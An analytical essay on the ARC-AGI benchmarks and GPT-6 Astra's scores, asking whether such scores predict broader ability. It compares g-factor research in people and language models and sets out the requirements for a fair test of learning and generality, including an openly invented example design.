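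OpenAI's July article shows that the company was studying the benchmark closely before it released Astra, but not that it trained Astra for the benchmark. ARC Prize's account of the results covers how Astra played and what it cost, but not its training data. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that data included the public games, imitations of them or large numbers of other games. Astra's place on the official leaderboard doesn't rule out special preparation.

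### Has the AGI era begun?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has claimed that the AGI era has begun. If he means AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, in terms of economically valuable work, a game score can't establish his claim. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score but gave no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from paid work (EconoTimes, 2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra's results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It repeats its statement from the launch that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI.

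Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player can often learn a rule from one try. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't conclude nearly as much from one recovery. Every game also has a fixed goal that someone can reach in about 20 minutes, whereas in much of life people have to decide what is worth doing and may never find out whether they chose well.

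These limits were there from the start, so the foundation didn't invent them after losing. But it had also encouraged people to expect a great deal from the test. Semafor covered the launch under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and quoted Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The technical paper says the official leaderboard should help the public judge how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

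A rapid rise in scores can be real progress even if a perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence. Astra has matched people's learning efficiency, the foundation's criterion for AGI, but only on 55 short games in a single format, and only if efficiency means the number of moves. The paper's standard for beating ARC-AGI-3 is slightly higher because it requires human-level efficiency on all the private games, including another 55 that ARC Prize reserves for its contest and that commercial models don't play.

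## Does a high ARC-AGI score predict ability elsewhere?

People care about ARC-AGI scores mainly because the scores might predict how well a model does other things, such as writing software or doing research. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. They check this by looking at how scores on the test relate to scores on other tests and to results in ordinary life. Chollet wrote in 2019 that an ideal benchmark of intelligence would be checked this way too, by comparing success on it with success at a range of real-world tasks.

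### Why intelligence tests work for people

There is good evidence that people's scores on intelligence tests predict their abilities elsewhere. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises it. A common factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance between people's scores on different mental tests. When researchers derive *g* from separate sets of tests, the resulting factors correlate at over 0.95. *g* also predicts how far people go in education, how well they do their jobs and how healthy they are.

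A psychologist can learn something about a child's prospects at school from puzzles that look nothing like schoolwork, even if *g* isn't a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. The prediction works on either account, as long as the abilities of the person being tested go together the way other people's do.

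### A short program that passed IQ tests

A high score on an IQ test needn't indicate broad ability in a machine. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program of about 960 lines that an undergraduate wrote in a quarter of a semester. It could continue number series, fill in missing letters, and complete words using a list of 25,143 words. On other kinds of question, it got the score that a random guess would earn on average. It still beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, including tests it hadn't been given before.

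This result does not show that the program could finish school. Psychologists know from testing a great many people that a person who is good at number series is usually good at other kinds of reasoning. However, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that there is no standard population of machines to test. A programmer can even write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

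They also found that *g* is a poor guide to what machines can do. Arithmetic is only weakly related to *g* in people, and machines are good at it. But machines can do well at continuing a series too, which is strongly related to *g*. Reading distorted letters probably has very little to do with *g*, yet websites used it to keep programs out.

The C-test, a more mathematical test that Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped to design, had the same problem. It rates the difficulty of each series by the length of the shortest program that generates it, an approach closely related to Chollet's. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their IQ test scores, but the 960-line program did slightly better than people on the C-test. A test with a precise definition and evidence of validity in people can therefore still measure something much narrower in a machine.

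Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also considered a test made up of whatever IQ questions machines currently fail. They thought its designers would have to replace the questions year after year, and that choosing questions this way would not make the test a better measure of intelligence. The same criticism could apply to successive versions of ARC-AGI, though Chollet chose the original puzzles based on a theory of intelligence and not only because machines failed them.

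### How have Chollet's predictions fared?

In his 2019 paper, Chollet lists "Test validity is not established" among ARC's weaknesses. He still predicts that a human-level ARC solver, given a handful of examples, could do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. As support, he notes that people's scores on similar tests predict their success at all kinds of mental work. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had warned against this step from people to machines. Chollet calls his claims "highly speculative" and says they might turn out to be completely wrong, especially if ARC has shortcuts he hasn't foreseen.

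A high ARC-AGI score does not predict ability elsewhere for every solver. A group of VARC networks matched the average paid online worker on ARC-AGI-1, yet VARC can only fill in grids. Chollet may have meant a higher standard than that average, but solving a few more puzzles probably wouldn't give VARC other abilities.

The prediction looks more accurate for general-purpose models. Those that score above 90% can also write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. But language models could already learn many simple tasks from a few examples in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1. They therefore had some of the abilities Chollet expected from an ARC solver years before any system solved the benchmark.

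Chollet also hoped that large studies of people would establish ARC's validity. The foundation surveyed its ARC-AGI-2 volunteers and found no clear link between their performance and their backgrounds, so the survey doesn't support ARC's validity. *g* predicts education and job performance, so scores on a good test of *g* should have at least a weak link with something like occupation. The survey may have been too crude to detect such a link.

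### Does a right answer predict nearby skills?

If a right answer shows that a model has understood a puzzle's rule, the model should also be able to use that rule in other tasks. *PotARCin* tested this on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles by asking models to define, classify, generate, edit and invert each rule. The last column below is the share of puzzles on which a model would pass all five tasks if passing one did not make it more likely to pass the others.

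| Model | Correct output grids | Passed all five tasks | Expected if the tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

Passing all five tasks is hard even for a solver who understands the rule. A solver who gets each task right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, passes all five only 59% of the time. All four models scored higher than the figures in the last column, which suggests that they often had some understanding of the rule that helped with several tasks.

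But the share of correct grids poorly predicted which model would do best. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 24 percentage points more grids right than Kimi K2.5 but passed all five tasks slightly less often. If the score doesn't reliably rank four models on tasks this close to the original, it may not reliably rank them on office work either.

### Is there a *g* factor in language models?

Several studies have looked for a general factor by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a single factor, and so did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Krakauer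 collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | About 30 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variance that the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
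| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% of variance |

The single factors are stronger than the one in people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found much the same with a different method. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both benchmarks. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

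The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which models and benchmarks they include. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline factor, which seems to separate models good at acting on a computer from models good at vision and mathematics. Krakauer found that the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. This might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

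### What could produce the factor?

Scores on different tests can rise together even when no shared ability causes the rise. Suppose a company trains each new model on more text about law, chemistry and French. Each model beats the last in all three subjects, so the scores correlate almost perfectly across models, even though learning French doesn't improve a model's chemistry.

Real models differ in this way. Developers train them on overlapping internet text, and newer models usually benefit from more data and computing power. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance on each of his five tests. When he removed this trend, the general factor still explained 77%, so among models of the same age, those that did better on one test also tended to do better on the others. Size could be one reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*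 (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their factor as general achievement, closer to acquired knowledge than to fluid reasoning. They didn't call it artificial general intelligence, because their tests were too narrow.

If a larger network with more data gets better at everything we test, it arguably doesn't matter much what we call the cause, as long as developers keep improving everything at once. But a company can also raise one score without the others by training a model heavily for that benchmark, and a correlation among earlier models doesn't rule this out.

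### Is ARC-AGI part of the pattern?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each of 264 models a single overall score based on 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The index correlates strongly with nearly all of these benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that this is expected because it calculates the index from them. Krakauer's five core tests don't include ARC-AGI. The "ARC" elsewhere in his data appears to be the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an unrelated set of school science questions.

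How strongly ARC-AGI scores correlate with a general factor would also depend on which systems are included. The correlation could well be strong among large language models, but it would be much weaker if the sample also included VARC and the other small networks, which solve many puzzles but would fail any exam in law or chemistry. A correlation found among language models therefore supports predictions about another language model with similar training, but gives little basis for predicting the abilities of a system made for an ARC contest.

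*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC leaves a large part of reasoning untested because it excludes language, and suggests that scores may be related to visual and spatial ability. It adds that a system that solves the puzzles by writing programs does use language, since it relies on what it has learned from code. A high score from such a system could partly reflect programming knowledge, and would then predict coding ability better than most other abilities.

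### Did ARC-AGI predict the big advances?

The ARC Prize Foundation argues from past advances in AI rather than from correlations. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading models began to show fluid reasoning, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 reflected the improvements that made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex useful. The Foundation calls signalling these advances the "capstone achievement" of the two versions.

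ARC-AGI-1 showed a much bigger difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models that followed than Krakauer's five tests did. Krakauer scales the results of those tests so that the weakest of his 19 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. GPT-4o already had 86 on that scale, but it scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1.

But the change also showed up on the other tests. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was at the top of Krakauer's scale, and it came out three months before o3-preview's ARC result.

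The claim about coding agents is weaker. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 existed, so at best the benchmark tracked the improvement of these tools. If exposure to similar puzzles raised scores on ARC-AGI-2, as the foundation believes, some of the rise came from practice on grids and was unrelated to coding.

Two successes are also a very small sample, and the foundation chose them after the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benchmark had a 30% chance of rising at about the right time for each event by luck. The chance of matching both would be 9%, so about five out of 59 benchmarks would match both, and their makers could all claim to have predicted the two biggest advances of the period.

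There may still be a real connection between ARC-AGI scores and other abilities. A program can check the answers to both coding problems and grid puzzles, so the same training methods could improve both. If so, ARC-AGI scores should predict performance in coding and mathematics better than performance in work that only a person can judge.

### How good is Astra at other things?

GPT-6 Astra is a newer test of the foundation's claim, because it scored far higher on the unfamiliar games than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the two models still tied at 61 on a broad index of abilities from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

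That tie depended on which tests the index included. It comes from the version in use when OpenAI launched Astra, and Artificial Analysis revised the index twice within days. On the 7 September version, Astra scores 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47. The revisions added harder tests of office work, a new version of a test of command-line work, and a test of business workflows. Astra is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

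| Test | Kind of task | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Unfamiliar games | +55 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | Command-line work | +19 percentage points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | +9 percentage points |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents | +4 percentage points |
| DeepSWE | Coding | −4 percentage points |
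| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | About +90 Elo |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from 44 occupations | About −45 Elo |

Elo ratings come from comparing two models' work side by side. On the usual scale, a model rated 45 points lower wins about 44% of these comparisons, so the drop on GDPval-AA is modest. Live Science also lists declines in customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

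Some of these results fit the idea that higher ARC-AGI scores go with better performance on tasks a program can check, such as command-line work. But Astra got worse on DeepSWE and better at long office projects, which doesn't fit that idea.

The drop on GDPval-AA may partly reflect how few steps Astra takes. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. Taking fewer steps raises a score on ARC-AGI-3 but might be a disadvantage when the task is to write a thorough report. Artificial Analysis doesn't say that this caused the lower score.

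Astra's mixed results show that a huge gain on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't always bring a similar gain elsewhere, but the games could still have some predictive value. Even if ARC-AGI-3 had a 0.73 correlation with another test, which is typical of Epoch AI's benchmarks, and scores followed a bell curve, the two tests would rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders nearly a quarter of the time. It is therefore quite ordinary for a model to improve greatly on one test and slip on a few others. The gain in ability was probably also smaller than the 55 points suggest, because the Standard harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by discarding its reasoning.

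Adding Claude Opus 5 to the comparison makes ARC-AGI-3 look like a somewhat better predictor. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Astra scored 8%, 30% and 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and 47, 51 and 53 on the revised index. The models rank in the same order on both, although with three models this would happen by chance one time in six. The differences on the index are also far smaller. Some of its tests may be too easy to separate the best models, as *AGC-Bench* (2026) says of an earlier version, but the results on individual tests don't suggest that Astra is eight times as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

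## What would a fair test of generality require?

Someone who asks whether a model is general may want to know what it can do now or how well it learns something new. These questions need different tests, because a model's training history is central to judging how well it learns but hardly matters to judging what it can do now.

A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know what the software can do now, and has no reason to penalize a program for having trained on ten million images. Chollet accepts skill as the right measure in such a case, as does Roitblat, whose own example is reading radiographs. The test images must be new to the software, since its score on images it trained on would be a poor guide to how well it would read the next patient's. But the test doesn't need to limit how much the software trains on other images.

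One reason to ask about learning is that tasks change. Chollet mentions self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants, which all need to cope with situations their makers didn't plan for. Learning ability also affects how much training data a system needs. If a company needed a million practice puzzles to teach a model one kind of problem, it may need a million more for the next kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for. Judging a system by this description requires knowing something about its design and training.

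Prior exposure does most damage to tests of learning, so they are the harder ones to make fair.

### A list of requirements

Chollet's main requirements for a fair comparison of people and machines follow from his formula, which gives a system less credit for its skill the more prior knowledge and practice it had.

- Shared scope: all the systems compared can learn the same range of tasks.
- Fixed level of skill: the test compares how much experience each system needs to reach the same level. Comparing the best scores that systems ever reach doesn't count as comparing their intelligence.
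- Similar priors: the test lists all the knowledge it assumes, and people and machines both start with roughly that knowledge.
- Unknown tasks: neither the system nor its developers know the test tasks in advance.
- Human-sized practice: nobody needs more practice or training data than a person could get through, and nobody can "buy" a better score with unlimited data.
- Stated validity: the test's makers show how success on it relates to success at real-world tasks.

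He also wanted different researchers testing the same system to reach the same conclusion.

| Requirement | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scope | Partly: grid puzzles only | Partly: grid puzzles only | Partly: short games only |
| Fixed level of skill | Yes: the exact grid | Yes: the exact grid | Yes: finishing a level |
| Similar priors | Listed but not enforced | Listed but not enforced | Listed but not enforced |
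| Unknown tasks | Partly: hidden, but similar to public ones | Partly: hidden, but similar to public ones | Mostly: hidden and unlike public ones |
| Human-sized practice | Only during the test | Only during the test | Only during the test, where moves count |
| Stated validity | Not established | Not established | Not established |

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to meeting these requirements, but no version controls what a model practised before the test. Chollet hoped to do this by choosing tasks that are hard to generate artificially. This hasn't worked, because contest entrants have trained on hundreds of thousands of machine-made puzzles.

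The list of priors has gaps too. Pfister and Jud point out that several ARC-AGI-1 puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which aren't on the list. Some use multiplication, which one can derive from addition. But one could then derive division and prime numbers, and the list doesn't specify how far such derivations may go.

Even when a test's tasks are hidden, developers can learn something about them from the scores their programs get. According to Pfister and Jud, contest entrants could run their programs on the private puzzles several hundred times. They never saw the puzzles, but they could keep whatever changes raised the score.

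### Keeping the tasks new

The ARC Prize Foundation's main defence is to make private tasks unlike the public ones, as it did for ARC-AGI-3, so that practice on the public tasks is less useful. But outsiders can't inspect the private tasks, so they have to trust the designers to have made them fair and solvable. The tasks also become less private each time someone tests a hosted model on them, and developers who know the format can still guess what sort of task might come up.

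A stronger measure is to write the tasks after a model is finished and its developer can no longer change it, so that it can't have trained on the test or on imitations of it. The designers also shouldn't try draft tasks on current models and keep the ones those models fail, because the result would then reflect that selection. And the tasks should use a new format, since a model might have practised extensively on an old one.

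Making new sets of tasks repeatedly is expensive because each set needs its own group of paid human participants. Models tested on different sets are also hard to compare, unless the testers keep the older models available and run them again. Even then, the new tasks may use ideas that other people have already written about.

Chollet suggests testing systems on new variants of known games. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent tester then measures how much experience it needs to learn related games that the developers haven't seen. Each variant has to be different enough that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly wouldn't play the variant perfectly, so a new level isn't enough. For instance, a system trained on the video game Dota 2 could then learn League of Legends, a game of the same genre. As a weaker test, it could play Dota 2 with unfamiliar characters,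 which a strong human player can do well on the first try.

This method is attractive because everybody knows what the practice was. People who have played the original game for years can take the same test, so both the people and the AI have experience. League of Legends would be a bad choice for testing a language model, though, because people have written a great deal about it. The variants would have to be new games, and a developer could prepare by inventing its own variants.

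A test that draws tasks from many domains is harder to prepare for. A developer can fairly easily generate a million grid puzzles to train on, but would need separate efforts for invented languages, simulated machines, and other domains. The testers then have to decide how much each domain counts. Acquired knowledge also becomes harder to exclude, since tasks in words, unlike grid puzzles, depend on language. Mixing domains works best if developers don't know which ones to expect.

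### Controlling the training

The other approach is to control, or at least find out, what a system learned before the test. Developers could disclose their training data, but they have commercial and legal reasons not to publish all of it, and nobody could read trillions of words. Searching the data for exact copies of the test tasks would miss close variants.

A more practical approach would be to ask the developer whether it trained the model on the benchmark's public tasks, whether it generated similar tasks and how many, and how many times the model attempted each task during reinforcement learning. An auditor could check the answers under a confidentiality agreement. The answers would have settled much of the argument about o3-preview, though they wouldn't show how many points the practice added.

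A contest could instead give all entrants the same limit on training data and computing, counted from the first adjustment of the network's parameters. Differences in their scores would then be better evidence about their learning methods. Pfister and Jud suggest taking training time into account in this way. They would also require systems to be compact, since a small program has less room for stored skills.

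Such a cap rules out the large commercial models, because their training already far exceeds any human-sized limit. Entrants could also fill the allowance with well-chosen practice tasks, or build their own knowledge into the design, as VARC's developers did. The method is good for finding out which algorithms learn efficiently, but it can't establish whether a particular product is general.

### Scoring the learning itself

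A final score reflects both what a system knew at the start and what it learned. A learning curve, which plots skill against the number of examples seen, partly separates the two. Chollet proposed a version of this as an improvement on ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker asks for a new input, proposes an answer, learns whether it is right, and repeats this until it reliably gets new inputs right. Its score is the amount of feedback it needed.

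This requires a program that can generate endless examples of each task, which conflicts with his advice to avoid tasks for which new data can be generated at will. Testers could get around this by keeping the generators secret. Measuring a curve also takes everyone more time than collecting a single answer.

Learning curves can also mislead, because a system that has practised on similar tasks may need only one example. Testers therefore have to check separately whether the tasks were familiar to the system.

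Testers also need to set the rules for the harness before anyone sees a result. For its official leaderboard, *ARC-AGI-3* specifies no tools and the same short prompt for every model, which says that the model is playing a game and should win. Yet GPT-6 Astra received two very different official scores, and people could cite whichever suited them. A tester could report both scores and still announce beforehand which one is the main result. The announcement should also state the rules on memory, tools, time and the number of attempts. A strict rule can handicap a model for reasons unrelated to learning, so testers may need to revise it, but only for the next test.

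### Arbitrary worlds or human games?

Some researchers have proposed quite different tests, and they disagree about where the tasks should come from.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that would work for a person, an animal or a machine of any ability and speed. The test-taker acts in a series of small artificial worlds and receives rewards, balanced so that acting at random earns zero on average. The test works as follows:

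1. It starts with the simplest worlds and allows only a microsecond in the first one.
2. After each world, it raises or lowers the complexity by half the average reward. A reward of 0.8 makes the next world 40% more complex, and a reward of −0.4 makes it 20% less complex.
3. It makes the next time slot half as long again.
4. It never uses the same world twice.
5. Whenever the tester stops, the score is the average reward so far.

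A person can't do anything in a microsecond, but the time slots grow quickly. The 36th lasts more than a second and the 47th more than two minutes, yet the first 47 together take only about six minutes. The tester therefore doesn't need to know in advance how fast or how clever the test-taker is. Failing on purpose to get back to easy worlds doesn't help, because the bad rewards count towards the average.

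Hernández-Orallo and Dowe include time in their test because otherwise it could reward searching through every possibility. ARC-AGI-3 is open to this objection because it counts moves but not the computation used to choose them.

Their rule against repeated worlds prevents memorising during the test, but a developer who knew how the worlds were generated could practise on millions of others beforehand. Chollet similarly objects to tests generated by a fixed program because someone could reverse-engineer the program. The only way to prepare for worlds as varied as all computable ones might be to become better at learning in general, but this is much less plausible for the mazes and board games that a practical version would probably use.

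Pfister and Jud also favour arbitrary worlds. They propose testing each system on its ability to achieve goals in ten simulated worlds that nobody has told it about. It might control a robot that builds housing on Mars, or use an alien body to produce a chemical on a gas planet with four spatial dimensions. In another world it could only watch and predict. No system would enter the same world twice, and systems would score better for achieving their goals more fully and in less time. Pfister and Jud admit that a system with enough training could still do fairly well without much intelligence, so they suggest counting training time and requiring compactness.

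People would probably do terribly on the four-dimensional planet, so they couldn't serve as a standard of comparison. The proposal also doesn't specify how to weigh results from one world against results from another, and simulating even one such world in detail would be a large project.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) want to test machines on the games that people design for other people, because such games draw on the abilities people use in life. They object that tests of all computable worlds give most of their weight to games nobody would want to build or play.

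The research team started with popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. A language model rewrote 100 of them as simple browser games, and team members played each one and asked for corrections. Each game took about 30 minutes to make. The team keeps 90% of the games private and plans to continue adding new ones. Players can also propose variants with new rules.

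The researchers compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. The models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they decided what to do. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

That figure is a geometric mean, so low scores pull it down heavily. Ying and colleagues set the human median in each game to 100 and counted anything below 1 as 1. A model that matched the median person in half the games and made no progress in the other half would score 10 overall. The models they tested made almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games and mostly reached 10 to 30% of the human level in the rest. Those models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

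The adapted games in *AI GameStore* represent human games well, since people judged them to be very similar to the originals. But that similarity weakens them as a test of learning, because anyone who has played the original has a head start, and so does a model trained on text about it. Ying and colleagues themselves list undisclosed training data as a risk of using existing games. The variants with new rules seem more promising for testing learning. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues for using novel games to test whether a system can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves from little experience.

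The choice between these proposals depends on what "general" means. Human games are a suitable test if it means that a machine can learn what people can learn. The broader claim that a machine can learn in any environment calls for tests in arbitrary worlds, though few people would say they could do this themselves.

### A design with numbers

One test can combine several of these controls. Suppose an independent group writes 50 new tasks after a developer finishes a model, ten in each of five domains: grid puzzles, invented languages, simulated machines, board games with new rules, and the paperwork of an imaginary office. Each task has a hidden rule and a generator that stays secret.

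Every test-taker gets the same examples in the same order. From the second example on, they guess each answer before seeing it. After 1, 4, 16 and 32 examples, they answer five new questions without feedback, and the share they get right measures their skill.

Each task also has an altered version with the same rule and examples. In the usual version, the symbols follow common conventions, such as ARC's numbering of colours or the left arrow key for moving left. The altered version shuffles these symbols without adding unusual characters.

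The group recruits 200 people, who each do one task from every domain in a 90-minute session. That makes 1,000 attempts, or ten for each version of each task. No person sees both versions of a task, because the first would give away the second. A model can do both if the testers clear its memory in between. At about $130 a session, paying the participants would cost $26,000.

The results below are invented. They show the percentage of right answers.

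| Examples seen | People, usual | People, altered | Model A, usual | Model A, altered | Model B, usual | Model B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 82 | 15 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | 56 | 52 | 88 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 90 | 58 |
| 32 | 88 | 85 | 90 | 87 | 90 | 70 |

A benchmark that reported only the final score on the usual tasks would score both models at 90%. Counting the examples each needed to reach 80% would make B look far better, since it needed one and A needed 16. But with the symbols shuffled, B never reaches 80%, while A and the people reach it by the 32nd example. B had probably learned the usual format well, and perhaps which rules tend to go with it.

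Results like A's would support a claim of generality, particularly if they held in all five domains. A model could learn somewhat more slowly than people and still have a good claim, as long as it improved steadily in every domain. Learning the grid puzzles and board games quickly but making no progress with the languages or the paperwork would count against the claim, because it would suggest that the model had practised on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

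A model that had practised with shuffled symbols could still pass this check. Writing the tasks after the model is finished helps, and so would ending each task with an extra question about a much larger case of the same rule.

Roitblat describes a puzzle that shows why the size of a problem matters. The solver must work out whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works, but it would have to start again for a larger board. Someone who notices that each domino covers one black and one white square, and that the missing corners are the same colour, can answer for both boards immediately. This solution could be in current models' training data, so the test would need new problems of the same type.

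Fifty tasks are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If a model learns 40 of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. If it learns eight of the ten tasks in one domain, the margin is about 25 points, so testers couldn't conclude much about a single domain without adding tasks.

### Can a test ever match the exposure?

One can object that no test could compare people and models fairly. A model has read more than anyone could in a thousand lifetimes, while a person has spent decades with a body among other people, and nobody can give either one the other's experience. Chollet says a fair comparison requires only "sufficiently similar" priors, but it's hard to see how a person's and a model's could count as similar.

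Roitblat makes a version of this objection about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. He cites the College Board, which runs the exam, as reporting that 20 hours of practice raises scores by 115 points. Language models have had access to far more practice material than a person could memorise in 20 hours, so he considers it absurd to give them such tests.

This is a good reason not to give models the SAT, but it doesn't rule out every test, because only relevant exposure matters. Universities accept SAT scores from students who have prepared for very different lengths of time, since the effect of preparation is limited and roughly known. Similarly, a test of new tasks can fairly compare people and models with enormously different pasts if neither past contains much that would help with those tasks, or if the testers can estimate how much it helps.

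Some of the most useful comparisons don't involve people's pasts. Model B had the same training for both the usual and the altered tasks, so the gap between its results can't be due to how much it has read in total. The human results are needed only to show how much harder the altered symbols make the tasks. Roitblat himself says that researchers will need carefully constructed experiments to find out whether an ability is general. He compares them to experiments from the 1980s on whether animals were using concepts or had only learned specific associations, where researchers also couldn't match a pigeon's past to a person's.

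The objection does rule out an exact ranking. If a model and a person learn a new task from the same 16 examples, nobody can use Chollet's formula to say which is more intelligent, because the prior knowledge and experience each brought to the task can't be measured. Researchers can still test the more modest claim that a given model learns unfamiliar tasks in several domains from about as many examples as an adult needs.
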